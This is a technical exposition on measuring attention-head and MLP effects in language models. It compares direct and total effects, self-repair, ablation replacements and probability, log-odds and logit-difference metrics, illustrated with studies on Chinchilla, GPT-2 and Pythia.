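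Three of these procedures could be said to measure the direct effect, but their scores differ by more than a factor of two. The total effect, 0.04, is about a tenth of the largest of these scores. A researcher who saw only the total effect might conclude that the main head hardly matters, although in the clean run it supplied half of the support directly and another quarter through the MLP.

### Why direct and indirect effects need not add up

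In the example with x and −0.7x, the direct effect of −1 and the indirect effect of +0.7 add up to the total. This works because the two contributions enter the logit as a sum. In general, writing m for g(x) and m* for g(x*), the total effect minus the other two is

f(x*, m*) − f(x*, m) − f(x, m*) + f(x, m)

This is an interaction term. It vanishes for all values only if f is one function of x plus another function of m.

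Suppose X and M are both 1 in the clean run and both become 0 when the researcher replaces X. If the output is X multiplied by M, setting either one to 0 makes the output 0, so the direct, indirect and total effects are all −1. If the output is the larger of X and M, it stays at 1 unless both are 0, so the direct and indirect effects are both 0 and the total effect is −1.

The final normalisation makes the readout nonlinear in this way, and so does softmax. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "B" directly and 3 more through a later head, giving "B" a clean logit of 6, while the other three letters have logits of 0. The two effects on the logit add up exactly, but the normalised probability drops don't, even in this simple case. The drop is 0.12 when either route is removed alone and 0.75 when both are removed. Some researchers define the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect,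 which makes the two add up to the total but includes the interaction in the indirect effect.

Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects, in Pearl's sense, added up to roughly the total effect for the top attention heads in GPT-2, which they described as surprising for a nonlinear model. The sum may have been close because the effects were small. Their measure is a proportional change in a ratio of probabilities, so if the underlying logit changes add, effects of 0.20 and 0.05 combine to 1.20 × 1.05 − 1 = 0.26, close to their sum of 0.25. The approximation would get worse for larger effects.

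### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in Chinchilla 70B. They calculated every component's contribution to the correct letter, relative to its average over the four letters, on 128 multiple-choice prompts from six topics that the model handles well. These calculations used the RMS of each clean run. A small group of 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect, which excluded components with consistently negative effects. Patching all 45 together into runs on other questions recovered most of the model's loss and accuracy, so the group as a whole carries the answer.

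They then patched each of the 45 components separately and let the rest of the model respond. The resulting total effects only loosely matched the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, that mixing activations from two prompts might have side effects, or that fixing the RMS might have distorted the direct effects.

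The shortfall is more striking than the raw comparison suggests. If a head adds 1 logit to the correct letter and nothing to the others, its direct effect on the correct letter is 0.75 relative to the four-letter average. On a question with a different answer, the same head contributes −0.25 to that letter. Patching between the two questions therefore changes the letter's relative logit by 1, if no later component responds. We would expect such heads to have larger total effects than direct effects.

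Head 18 in layer 24 showed the opposite pattern, with a small direct effect and a very large total one. It attends from the last token to the text of the correct option. Path patching from this head to later ones showed that it strongly influences where they attend. The later heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct-letter heads, attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. In the planet example, a head like this would attend to "Mercury", and a later head would then raise the logit of "B". A measure that freezes the later head would assign almost no effect to the earlier one.

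There may be more such heads, because Lieberum and colleagues measured total effects only for components already on their list of 45. They had considered using total effects to remove false positives, since a later component might cancel what an earlier one writes. They dropped the idea after examining 1,024 prompts. A component's total effect varied widely from prompt to prompt, and head 26 in layer 30 had a median of zero but a sizeable effect on some questions. Almost all of the components had negative total effects when the correct answer was B, which they couldn't explain. They suspected that backup behaviour was distorting the results.

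### Measuring how later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues studied this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the token the model ranked highest. For each prompt, they measured the contribution of each whole attention and MLP layer in the clean run. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the later layers recompute, and measured every contribution again.

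In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of such a replacement was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement can also damage whatever depends on the missing layer. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs also lowered the top token's logit less after the replacement than they had in the clean run.

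Their measure of compensation adds up these changes:

Compensatory effect = Σ (contribution after the replacement − contribution in the clean run)

where the sum runs over all later attention and MLP layers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relation between a layer's direct effect and the compensation was closest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance, and nearly all of the compensation there came from MLPs. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as one would expect of layers that mainly supply information to later ones.

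The result also counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that backup heads may come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours redundancy. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, and its layers still compensated.

### Self-repair in single heads

Replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore replaced single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model, and tested several model families. They define self-repair as

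self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the total change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own contribution. In the toy model, the logit falls by 0.20 under ordinary patching and the head's contribution falls by 1.24, so self-repair is −0.20 − (−1.24) = 1.04 logits.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

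Some of the repair has nothing to do with later heads or MLPs. In Pythia-1B, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so nothing follows the last layer's heads except the final normalisation, and yet those heads showed self-repair too. If S is the normalisation factor in the clean run and S′ is the factor after the replacement, the change in the logit for such a head is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

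The swap at the end of the toy model follows this formula. S/S′ is 5/3.61, or about 1.39, so the rescaling adds 0.96 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 1.72, for a net change of −0.76. Real ratios are usually much closer to 1, but the rescaling applies to the whole logit, not just one head's share, so a ratio of 1.02 still adds 0.3 to a clean logit of 15. That can cancel a good part of a single head's contribution.

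Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, the normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Lieberum and colleagues had found that patching one component changes the final RMS only slightly, but they warned that this might not hold for zero ablation in the last few layers.

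Much of the rest involves MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output and cancel less when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The most important neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so researchers had no fixed set of backup neurons to freeze.

Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation or using path patching. Freezing has a drawback, because it puts the model in a state that no prompt could produce, where one output changes but every later output stays as it was. They also think that self-repair affects estimates of each component's importance more than it affects the search for important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even after losing part of their measured effect, but borderline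 components can end up on the wrong side of a threshold.

It is less clear how to judge a head with a large direct effect when later components fully compensate for its removal. The direct effect is the better guide to what produced the answer in the clean run, and the compensation is partly a product of the experiment. The total effect measures what would happen to the model without that head, so a low total effect is correct here.

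Tan and colleagues try to cover both direct and indirect contributions in *HydraHead*. They score each head with the later attention outputs frozen, then use path patching to find earlier heads that feed the high-scoring ones. They repeat this until they find no new heads, which took about two rounds for long-context retrieval. Each head's importance comes from the larger of its two scores, so a head like the one in layer 24 of Chinchilla would still rank highly. A backup head would probably score low on both, because it does little in a clean run and the freezing keeps it from taking over.

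## How the replacement activation sets the intervened probability

P_int is undefined until the researcher chooses a replacement for the head's output. Every intervention compares the clean output with this replacement, so a different replacement can change the same head's score on the same prompt, even with all later components frozen.

### One head and four replacements

Suppose the vocabulary in the earlier planet question includes other words besides the four letters. A late head adds log 8 (about 2.08) to the logits of all four letters, since a letter should come next, and a further log 4 (about 1.39) to the logit of "B". In the clean run, the exponentials of the logits are 128 for "B", 8 for each of the other letters and 8 for all the remaining tokens together. They sum to 160, so "B" has a probability of 0.80.

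The researcher freezes everything after the head, including the normalisation factor, and tries each kind of replacement. The mean activation comes from many four-option questions whose answers are spread evenly over the letters.

| Replacement | What the head now adds | Probability of "B" | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Mean | log 8 to every letter, plus a quarter of log 4 to each | 0.52 | 0.35 |
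| Resampled, same answer | log 8 to every letter, log 4 to "B" | 0.80 | 0 |
| Resampled, different answer | log 8 to every letter, log 4 to another letter | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactual (Mercury and Earth swapped) | log 8 to every letter, log 4 to "D" | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The zero vector removes both jobs, so its score measures the effect of everything the head writes. The mean leaves the first job intact and spreads the second over the four letters. A resampled output scores either 0 or 0.55, with an average of 0.41 over many draws. This average differs from the mean output's score because softmax is nonlinear. Lieberum and colleagues require the second prompt to have a different answer, which would exclude the draws that score 0 and raise the average to 0.55.

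The counterfactual score of 0.55 also includes the effect of support for "D", which the head didn't provide in the clean run. If the head merely stopped favouring "B" and still supported the letters in general, the probability would be 0.50 and the drop 0.375. The new support for "D" adds the remaining 0.175.

Suppose a different head only does the first job, with other components supplying the extra support for "B". Zeroing this head lowers the probability of "B" to 0.59, a drop of 0.26. The drop is 0 under all the other replacements, because the head writes the same thing on every four-option question. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep whatever is constant, such as generic grammar. This is useful for finding out how the model chooses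 between letters, but a counterfactual prompt that changes only the answer is unsuitable for finding out how the model comes to answer with a letter at all.

The choice of reference prompts therefore matters as much as the choice to use a mean. If the researcher averaged over ordinary web text, where a lone letter rarely comes next, the mean would probably contain little support for letters, and the format head would get a high score again. Li and Subramani use zero ablation in their main experiments and repeat them with a mean over the task's corrupted inputs, a much narrower reference than web text.

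### Outputs the model never produces

Nothing in training makes zero a neutral replacement. A head may write a large constant vector on every prompt, and later components learn to work with that vector present. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task could for this reason disturb later components that are relevant. In its experiments, a submodel needed more components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with means. A component can therefore score high under zero ablation because zeroing it disturbs later components. Freezing everything after the component, including the final normalisation, prevents this.

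Mean outputs can also be unusual. The mean in the table supports all four letters equally, which the head doesn't do on any single question. A resampled output is one the head actually produced, but it is added to a residual stream from a different prompt.

The damage can be hard to interpret when researchers overwrite several heads. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of about 5 to 10 heads in two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7B version. One group consisted of heads that became active after the reasoning training, and another came from a circuit for trivia questions. In the smaller model, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%. Zeroing the trivia heads lowered the scores on AIME 2024 and three other benchmarks to 0. One of these was GPQA, a set of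 four-option science questions where guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. In the 7B model, zeroing either group raised the AIME 2024 score, from 40.0% to 53.3% for the reasoning heads and to 50.0% for the trivia heads.

The smaller model's collapse could mean that everything it does depends on the trivia heads, or that replacing their outputs with zeros disrupts the later layers. Repeating the test with mean outputs instead of zeros would help distinguish these explanations. The results are weak evidence that the reasoning heads are specific to reasoning, since in one model a different group did far more damage and in the other the mathematics score went up.

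The choice of replacement matters even more when a large part of the model is replaced. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports one measurement on which zero, mean and resampled replacements agreed to within seven points. But when the experiment kept only a circuit and replaced everything outside it, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled outputs. Zeros did better because they also removed components outside the circuit that had been lowering the answer's logit, so that logit could end up higher than in the intact model.

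### Random noise and matched prompts

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the source of the corrupted activations matters by comparing two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The other swaps in a similar token, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Their experiments use denoising, but in a noising experiment, any abnormality in the corrupted run would enter P_int through the replacement activation.

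The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of MLP layers at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model looks up facts. With swapped subjects, the peak almost disappeared. When the number of adjacent layers was varied, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapped tokens gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect.

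They also searched GPT-2 small again for the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", they corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The two methods detected different heads. With probability as the measure, they detected one of the three Name Mover Heads by swapping the name and none by adding noise, but only noise revealed a head that registers repeated names. Measuring probability also missed one of the two heads that oppose the right name, which they detected with logit difference. Under noise, head 0.10 had a negative effect, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. This head is in the first layer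 and reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely vanished.

The best evidence that noise puts the model in an abnormal state comes from the Name Mover Heads. On 500 clean prompts, they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After the name swap, they attended similarly to the new right answer. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, which reduce the Name Movers' attention to the wrong name. This recovered all of the logit difference in the swapped runs (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half in the noisy ones (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from models of up to 6 billion parameters. They still recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable swap exists.

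A matched prompt only reveals heads that respond to the tokens it changes. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", the three Name Movers mostly went undetected, but when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly all of their methods detected all three. They therefore suggest trying several choices of token.

### Mean and resampled outputs in a successor head

The choice between mean and resampled outputs seems to matter less, at least for one head. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied heads that advance a sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". They took 128 random passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and measured how much Pythia-1.4B's loss rose when they overwrote such a head. They then sorted the rise by what the head had been doing at the time. The shares that came from advancing a sequence were:

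| Effect measured | Mean output | Resampled output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Changing the replacement moved these shares by at most about 5 percentage points, while switching from the direct to the indirect effect moved them by almost 30. The distinction between the two effects therefore matters, but the main text describes the direct measurement in words that match the appendix's definition of the indirect one. The appendix is probably the better guide, because its definitions are explicit and it labels the 38.2% result as direct.

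The agreement doesn't extend to zeros or matched prompts, which Gould and colleagues did not include. They drew both kinds of output from varied text and averaged over repeated draws when resampling, so the two had similar reference distributions. A share of the total rise in loss is also a coarse measure, and the scores on individual prompts may have differed much more.

### Overwriting the wrong numbers

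All of this assumes that the code replaces the output of the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that did not. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768, in which the first 64 belong to the first head, and then multiplies the list by an output matrix. Each of the 768 resulting numbers can contain something from every head.

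The faulty program zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication instead of before it, so it removed a slice of the layer's combined output and left the rest of the intended head's contribution in place. The same mistake would invalidate a mean or counterfactual replacement.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small is given four random words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. The score was the fall in the log-probability of the right word, because accuracy was already 99.5%, too near its ceiling to register small changes. Across all 144 heads, the two versions' scores correlated at 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. A program with this error still produces a plausible ranking, so the error is easy to miss. Huang's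 code includes a test that the intervention changes only the requested head's numbers before the multiplication.

The correct version still needed something to compare its scores with. Huang chose the top five heads on 100 examples and measured them again on 100 others. Zeroing one of them at a time lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies a probability by about 0.66 and so corresponds to a normalised drop of 0.34. Two kinds of control put this figure in context:

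- For the random control, Huang drew five heads from the whole model 1,000 times. Their average effect was 0.029, and 90% of the draws fell between −0.033 and 0.113.
- For the layer-matched control, each draw kept the number of heads per layer the same as in the top five but used other heads. The average was 0.051, with 90% of draws between 0.001 and 0.098.

No draw of either kind reached 0.412. Layer matching matters here because four of the top five heads are in the first two layers, where zeroing a head can disturb almost everything that follows. The controls needed no extra runs, since Huang drew them from the scores already computed for each head. They therefore don't measure the effect of removing five heads together, which would need new runs with random sets.

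The five heads mattered more than others in the controls, but they could matter to any task, so Huang subtracted each head's effect on simple addition. The remaining advantage of the top five was 0.139, and about 8% of random draws did at least as well. In a planned repeat with 500 examples, the advantage shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of draws matched it. In DistilGPT2 the advantage was clear. Huang replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and did not try mean or resampled outputs, so some of the effect in GPT-2 may come from using zeros.

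### Replacements that an algorithm learns

Some methods replace only a learned part of an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction d in the residual stream. Ordinary patching adds Δ, the state on the second prompt minus the state on the first, while DAS adds only the component of Δ along d. DAS often changes the answer more than ordinary patching does, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that DAS isolates the relevant concept more cleanly.

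Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that a larger effect needs no such explanation. To first order, replacing the component along d changes the log odds of one answer over another by

(w · d)(d · Δ)

where d has length 1 and w is the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. Swapping the whole state changes them by w · Δ. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole swap has an effect of 1, but the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207. Replacing the component along that direction moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the change of prompt never touched. The rest of Δ has an effect of −0.207 and would move the state back, but the method leaves it out.

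If all pairs of prompts share one readout direction, at an angle θ to the average change in the state, a single direction can have at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole swap. The median angle in the two-answer tasks studied was 79.7°, which allows a factor of about 3.3. For a two-answer question with P_clean = 0.80, a whole swap that lowers the log-odds by 1 gives a normalised drop of 0.26. A learned direction with three times the effect lowers the log-odds by 3 and gives a drop of 0.79.

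The experiments covered 90 tasks and 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the readout, DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than the whole swap in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole swap, depending on the model. Changing only the loss, so that DAS was trained to match the whole swap's effect, brought the result within a median of 3.0% of that target. The training objective therefore accounts for most of the excess.

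In six small models, DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested earlier in the network. For a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole state at a verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire prompt, while replacing only the learned direction produced 86%. Freezing later attention removed nearly all of the excess at the verb but none at the final position, where direct effects arise, so freezing later components does not protect against inflation there.

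Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation alongside the effect of any learned direction at the same place. If the whole swap has no effect but the learned direction does, then intervening there can change the model's output, but this is poor evidence that the model normally uses that place. Researchers disagree about whether such effects are illusions or reveal structure the model could use, and the comparison doesn't settle that. The numbers also don't carry over to steering, where researchers add a vector that doesn't come from a second prompt. The difference between two classes' average activations, which requires no training, had nearly as large an effect as the whole swap, so the warning mainly applies to directions trained to produce a large effect.

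### Choosing a replacement

Setting an activation to zero is suitable for testing what happens when a component is deleted. If an engineer prunes a head, the rest of the model will receive nothing from it, so the test should include the unusual state this creates. Zeros also require no reference prompts, but they are a poor choice for explaining how a model picks one option over another.

A mean output needs only one intervened run per prompt and keeps what the reference prompts have in common. It works well for comparing many heads on a well-defined task, as long as the reference prompts balance the possible answers. If "B" were correct in most of them, the mean would still support "B" and the drop would be too small. Resampling avoids artificial averages, but its score depends on the draw. It therefore needs several runs per prompt and a rule for handling draws that have the same answer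 as the prompt.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation also replaces the activation with a constant. It starts from the mean and adjusts it to minimise the model's loss. If the adjustment succeeds, no other constant gives a lower loss on the prompts used to fit it, so the loss that remains comes from information that no constant could supply. The optimisation makes the measured effect smaller, the opposite of what DAS does. Because it minimises average loss, the probability drop on a particular prompt can still be larger than with the mean.

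For a question like the one about planets, a matched counterfactual prompt is usually the best starting point, but a second replacement is worth adding to detect heads that process the format. The format head in the example scores 0 with the swapped question and 0.26 with zeros, and the two scores together identify its function better than either does alone.

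## Relative drops compared with differences, log-probabilities and odds

Running the model with and without the chosen replacement gives two sets of next-token probabilities, which a researcher can combine into one number in several ways. One is the normalised probability drop, or relative drop for short.

### Six measures of one change

In the planet question, which has a vocabulary of four letters, "B" has a logit of 2.48, the other letters have logits of 0, and P_clean is 0.80. Overwriting head 1 lowers B's logit to 1.50, which reduces B's probability to 0.60. Overwriting head 2 doesn't change B's logit but raises D's from 0 to 1.61, which reduces B's probability to 0.63. The common measures, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

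| Measure | Formula | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | P_clean − P_int | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Relative drop | (P_clean − P_int) / P_clean | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Log-probability drop | log P_clean − log P_int | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Log-odds drop | log(P_clean / (1 − P_clean)) − log(P_int / (1 − P_int)) | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Drop in logit difference, B against D | (z_B − z_D) in the clean run minus (z_B − z_D) in the intervened run | 0.98 | 1.61 |
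| KL divergence | Σ_t P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P_int(t)) | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The absolute, relative, log-probability and log-odds drops depend only on the probability of "B". The logit difference compares "B" with one other chosen token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence includes every token, weighting each by its clean probability. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether a head raised or lowered the probability of "B".

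The relative drop and the log-probability drop are two ways of writing the same ratio. If L is the log-probability drop, then exp(−L) = P_int / P_clean, and so

relative drop = 1 − exp(−L)

For small effects, L and the relative drop are nearly equal (L = 0.05 gives a relative drop of 0.049). They diverge for large effects because L has no upper limit, while the relative drop can't reach 1. L values of 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 give relative drops of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999. L is also the increase in the model's usual training loss, −log P, on that token, so the formula converts a loss increase on a single prompt into a relative drop. It doesn't convert loss increases averaged over prompts.

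The log-odds drop contains the log-probability drop and one more term:

log-odds drop = log(P_clean / P_int) + log((1 − P_int) / (1 − P_clean))

The extra term measures how much the combined probability of all other tokens has grown. For head 1 it is log(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.69, and adding this to 0.29 gives 0.98.

### Rankings on a single prompt

Suppose a researcher overwrites every head in turn on one prompt and always tracks the same answer. P_clean is then a constant, and P_int is the only thing that differs between heads. As P_int increases, the measures change at these rates:

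- absolute drop: −1
- relative drop: −1 / P_clean
- log-probability drop: −1 / P_int
- log-odds drop: −1 / (P_int · (1 − P_int))

All four measures decrease as P_int increases, for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. On a single prompt, they therefore rank the heads identically, from the one that supports the answer most to the one that opposes it most, with the same ties. A paper that lists the top ten heads on one prompt will get the same list with any of the four.

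This holds only if the option set stays the same and the scores keep their signs. Some researchers rank heads by the size of the effect in either direction, and then the order can change. If overwriting a head raises "B" from 0.80 to 0.95, the change is 0.15 in probability and 1.56 in log-odds. Head 1's effect is larger in probability (0.20) but smaller in log-odds (0.98). Cut-offs such as "two standard deviations from the average head" also don't carry over from one measure to another, because the mean and standard deviation depend on the scale.

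Logit difference and KL divergence can rank heads in a different order even when signs are kept, as they do for heads 1 and 2. Head 1 changes only B's logit, so its drop in log-odds equals its drop in logit difference. Head 2 changes only the logit of D, the rival in the logit difference, and scores higher than head 1 on that measure even though "B" keeps more of its probability. If every head tested lowered only the answer's own logit, all six measures would rank the heads in the same order.

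Zeroing the format head from the earlier example, which raises all four letters equally, gives a relative drop of 0.26 but doesn't change the logit difference between "B" and "D". Zhang and Nanda use a similar head, which raises the logits of all names, to argue for logit difference when the question is how a model picks between two names. Leaving out the effect of such a head is a disadvantage when the question is why the model answers with a name at all.

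Their experiments show that this choice can change which position appears to matter more. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at different words of a factual prompt and compared the last token of the subject with the tokens in the middle of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, the summed effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large in probability but only 1.22 times as large in logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect only in probability.

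Probability also cannot fall below zero, which explains why it missed one of the two opposing heads in GPT-2 small. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the runs with swapped names, so restoring an opposing head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The detection threshold was −0.027, and the missed head, 11.10, scored −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the probability measure missed both heads, while logit difference still found them. With noising instead of denoising, the upper limit described earlier restricts the measured effect of opposing heads.

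### The same measures on different questions

When P_clean varies, the measures no longer have to agree. Consider interventions on three questions with very different clean probabilities.

| Change in the answer's probability | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Log-probability drop | Log-odds drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.10 |
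| 0.02 to 0.002 | 0.018 | 90% | 2.30 | 2.32 |

The absolute drop is largest for the change from 0.50 to 0.25. The relative drop and the log-probability drop are largest for the change from 0.02 to 0.002. In log-odds, the changes at the two extremes are almost the same size, and each is more than twice as large as the change from 0.50 to 0.25. Yet the relative drop is 0.9% for the change near 1 and 90% for the change near 0.

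The two terms in the log-odds formula explain the match. Going from 0.02 to 0.002 divides the answer's probability by ten and barely changes the remaining probability. Going from 0.999 to 0.99 barely changes the answer's probability but multiplies the remaining probability by ten, from 0.001 to 0.01. The log-odds drop includes both changes, whereas the relative drop includes only the fall in the answer's probability. These gaps arise because softmax turns equal steps in a logit into unequal steps in probability.

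The same problem affects comparisons between models. If a larger model gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and a smaller one gives 0.60, a head that adds the same amount to the logit in both will have a much lower relative drop in the larger model. This difference does not show that the larger model spreads the computation over more heads. Reporting P_clean and P_int alongside the score makes such comparisons easier to check, because a reader can calculate all the measures in this table from those two numbers.

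### The argument for log-odds

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, make the most explicit case for log-odds. They told Llama-2 chat models to complete a fact truthfully in one word, but forbade one particular word. If the sentence is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and the forbidden word is "California", the model usually gives a wrong answer. Compared with forbidding a wrong answer, forbidding the right one lowered the right answer's odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

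Each component's role in suppressing the right answer in the 7B model was measured by taking a run in which the forbidden word was a wrong answer and swapping in that component's output from a run in which the forbidden word was the right answer. All other outputs kept their values, so the score is a direct effect. The 1,057 components (1,024 heads, 32 MLPs and the embedding) were ranked by the average change in log-odds. Swapping in the outputs of the top 35 together suppressed the right answer as strongly as forbidding it did.

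Their appendix explains the choice of measure with a rise from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability goes up by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01, but the answer's logit has to rise by 9.22 if all other logits stay fixed. A measure based on probability or log-probability would make this look like a trivial change, although something inside the model must have changed a great deal. At the low end, log-probability works well. A fall from 1% to 0.0001% is a drop of about 9.2 in both log-probability and log-odds. (The paper prints 0.00001% for this mirror case, which has one zero too many.)

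Adding c to one logit, with the others fixed, changes that token's log-odds by exactly c. The odds of token i are exp(z_i) / S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all other logits. Adding c to z_i multiplies the odds by exp(c) and so adds c to their logarithm. This change doesn't depend on the token's starting probability, whereas the relative drop does.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a related reason based on how transformers work. A component adds a vector to the residual stream, so it can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but it can't easily multiply that difference by 1.5 or add 0.20 to a probability. They note that increasing one logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

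Log-odds also have the advantage that independent evidence adds up, so if each component gave independent evidence for or against the answer, the log-odds drop for a group would be the sum of its members' drops. In *Forbidden Facts* this was roughly true for small groups, but for larger ones the sum was smaller than the actual joint effect. Some shortfall is expected, because the final normalisation depends on the whole stream and components also change the logits of other tokens.

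The relative drop is nearly useless for comparing suppression effects this strong. Suppose the clean probability is 0.96. Dividing the odds by 1,000 gives a relative drop of 0.976, and dividing them by a million gives 0.99998. On a heatmap, both would look like complete removal. Log-odds distinguish the two, but values from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. The paper's average log-odds change of −3.055 is in base 10, which is about −7.0 in natural logarithms.

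### Logit differences and whole distributions

When the task has one obvious wrong answer, logit difference has the same advantages as log-odds because it equals the log-odds between the two answers (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). On the sentences about giving something to one of two people, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

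They then divide by the clean value, just as the relative drop does:

fractional logit difference decrease = 1 − LD_int / LD_clean

where LD is the logit difference. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect this ratio, unlike a ratio of plain logits. A score of 1 means that the two names have become equally probable, and anything above 1 means that the wrong name has taken the lead. On a sentence with the average difference of 3.5, one of their interventions, which scored 46.7%, would reduce the difference to about 1.9. Counting only the two names, the right one would go from 0.97 to 0.87, a relative drop of only 11%.

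The same intervention changed the model's choice of name in 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues use this to argue against counting flipped answers. A component that moves the model almost halfway to the other name rarely flips the answer on its own, but three such components together would flip it reliably.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference can mislead too, because it can change through a rise in the right answer's logit or a fall in the wrong one's. In denoising, the corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that probability and look like a recovery. They suggest checking the two answers separately. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) avoids choosing a single wrong answer for comparison by comparing the change in the correct option's logit with the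 change in the mean logit of all four options. This measure also detects components that support the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

KL divergence suits questions about the whole output, such as whether a reduced circuit still behaves like the full model. If a change leaves the answer's probability at 0.80 but moves all the remaining probability from "A" to "D", KL divergence detects it, while every measure based on the answer alone would be 0. However, KL divergence also includes irrelevant changes, such as a shift between two spellings of an unlikely word.

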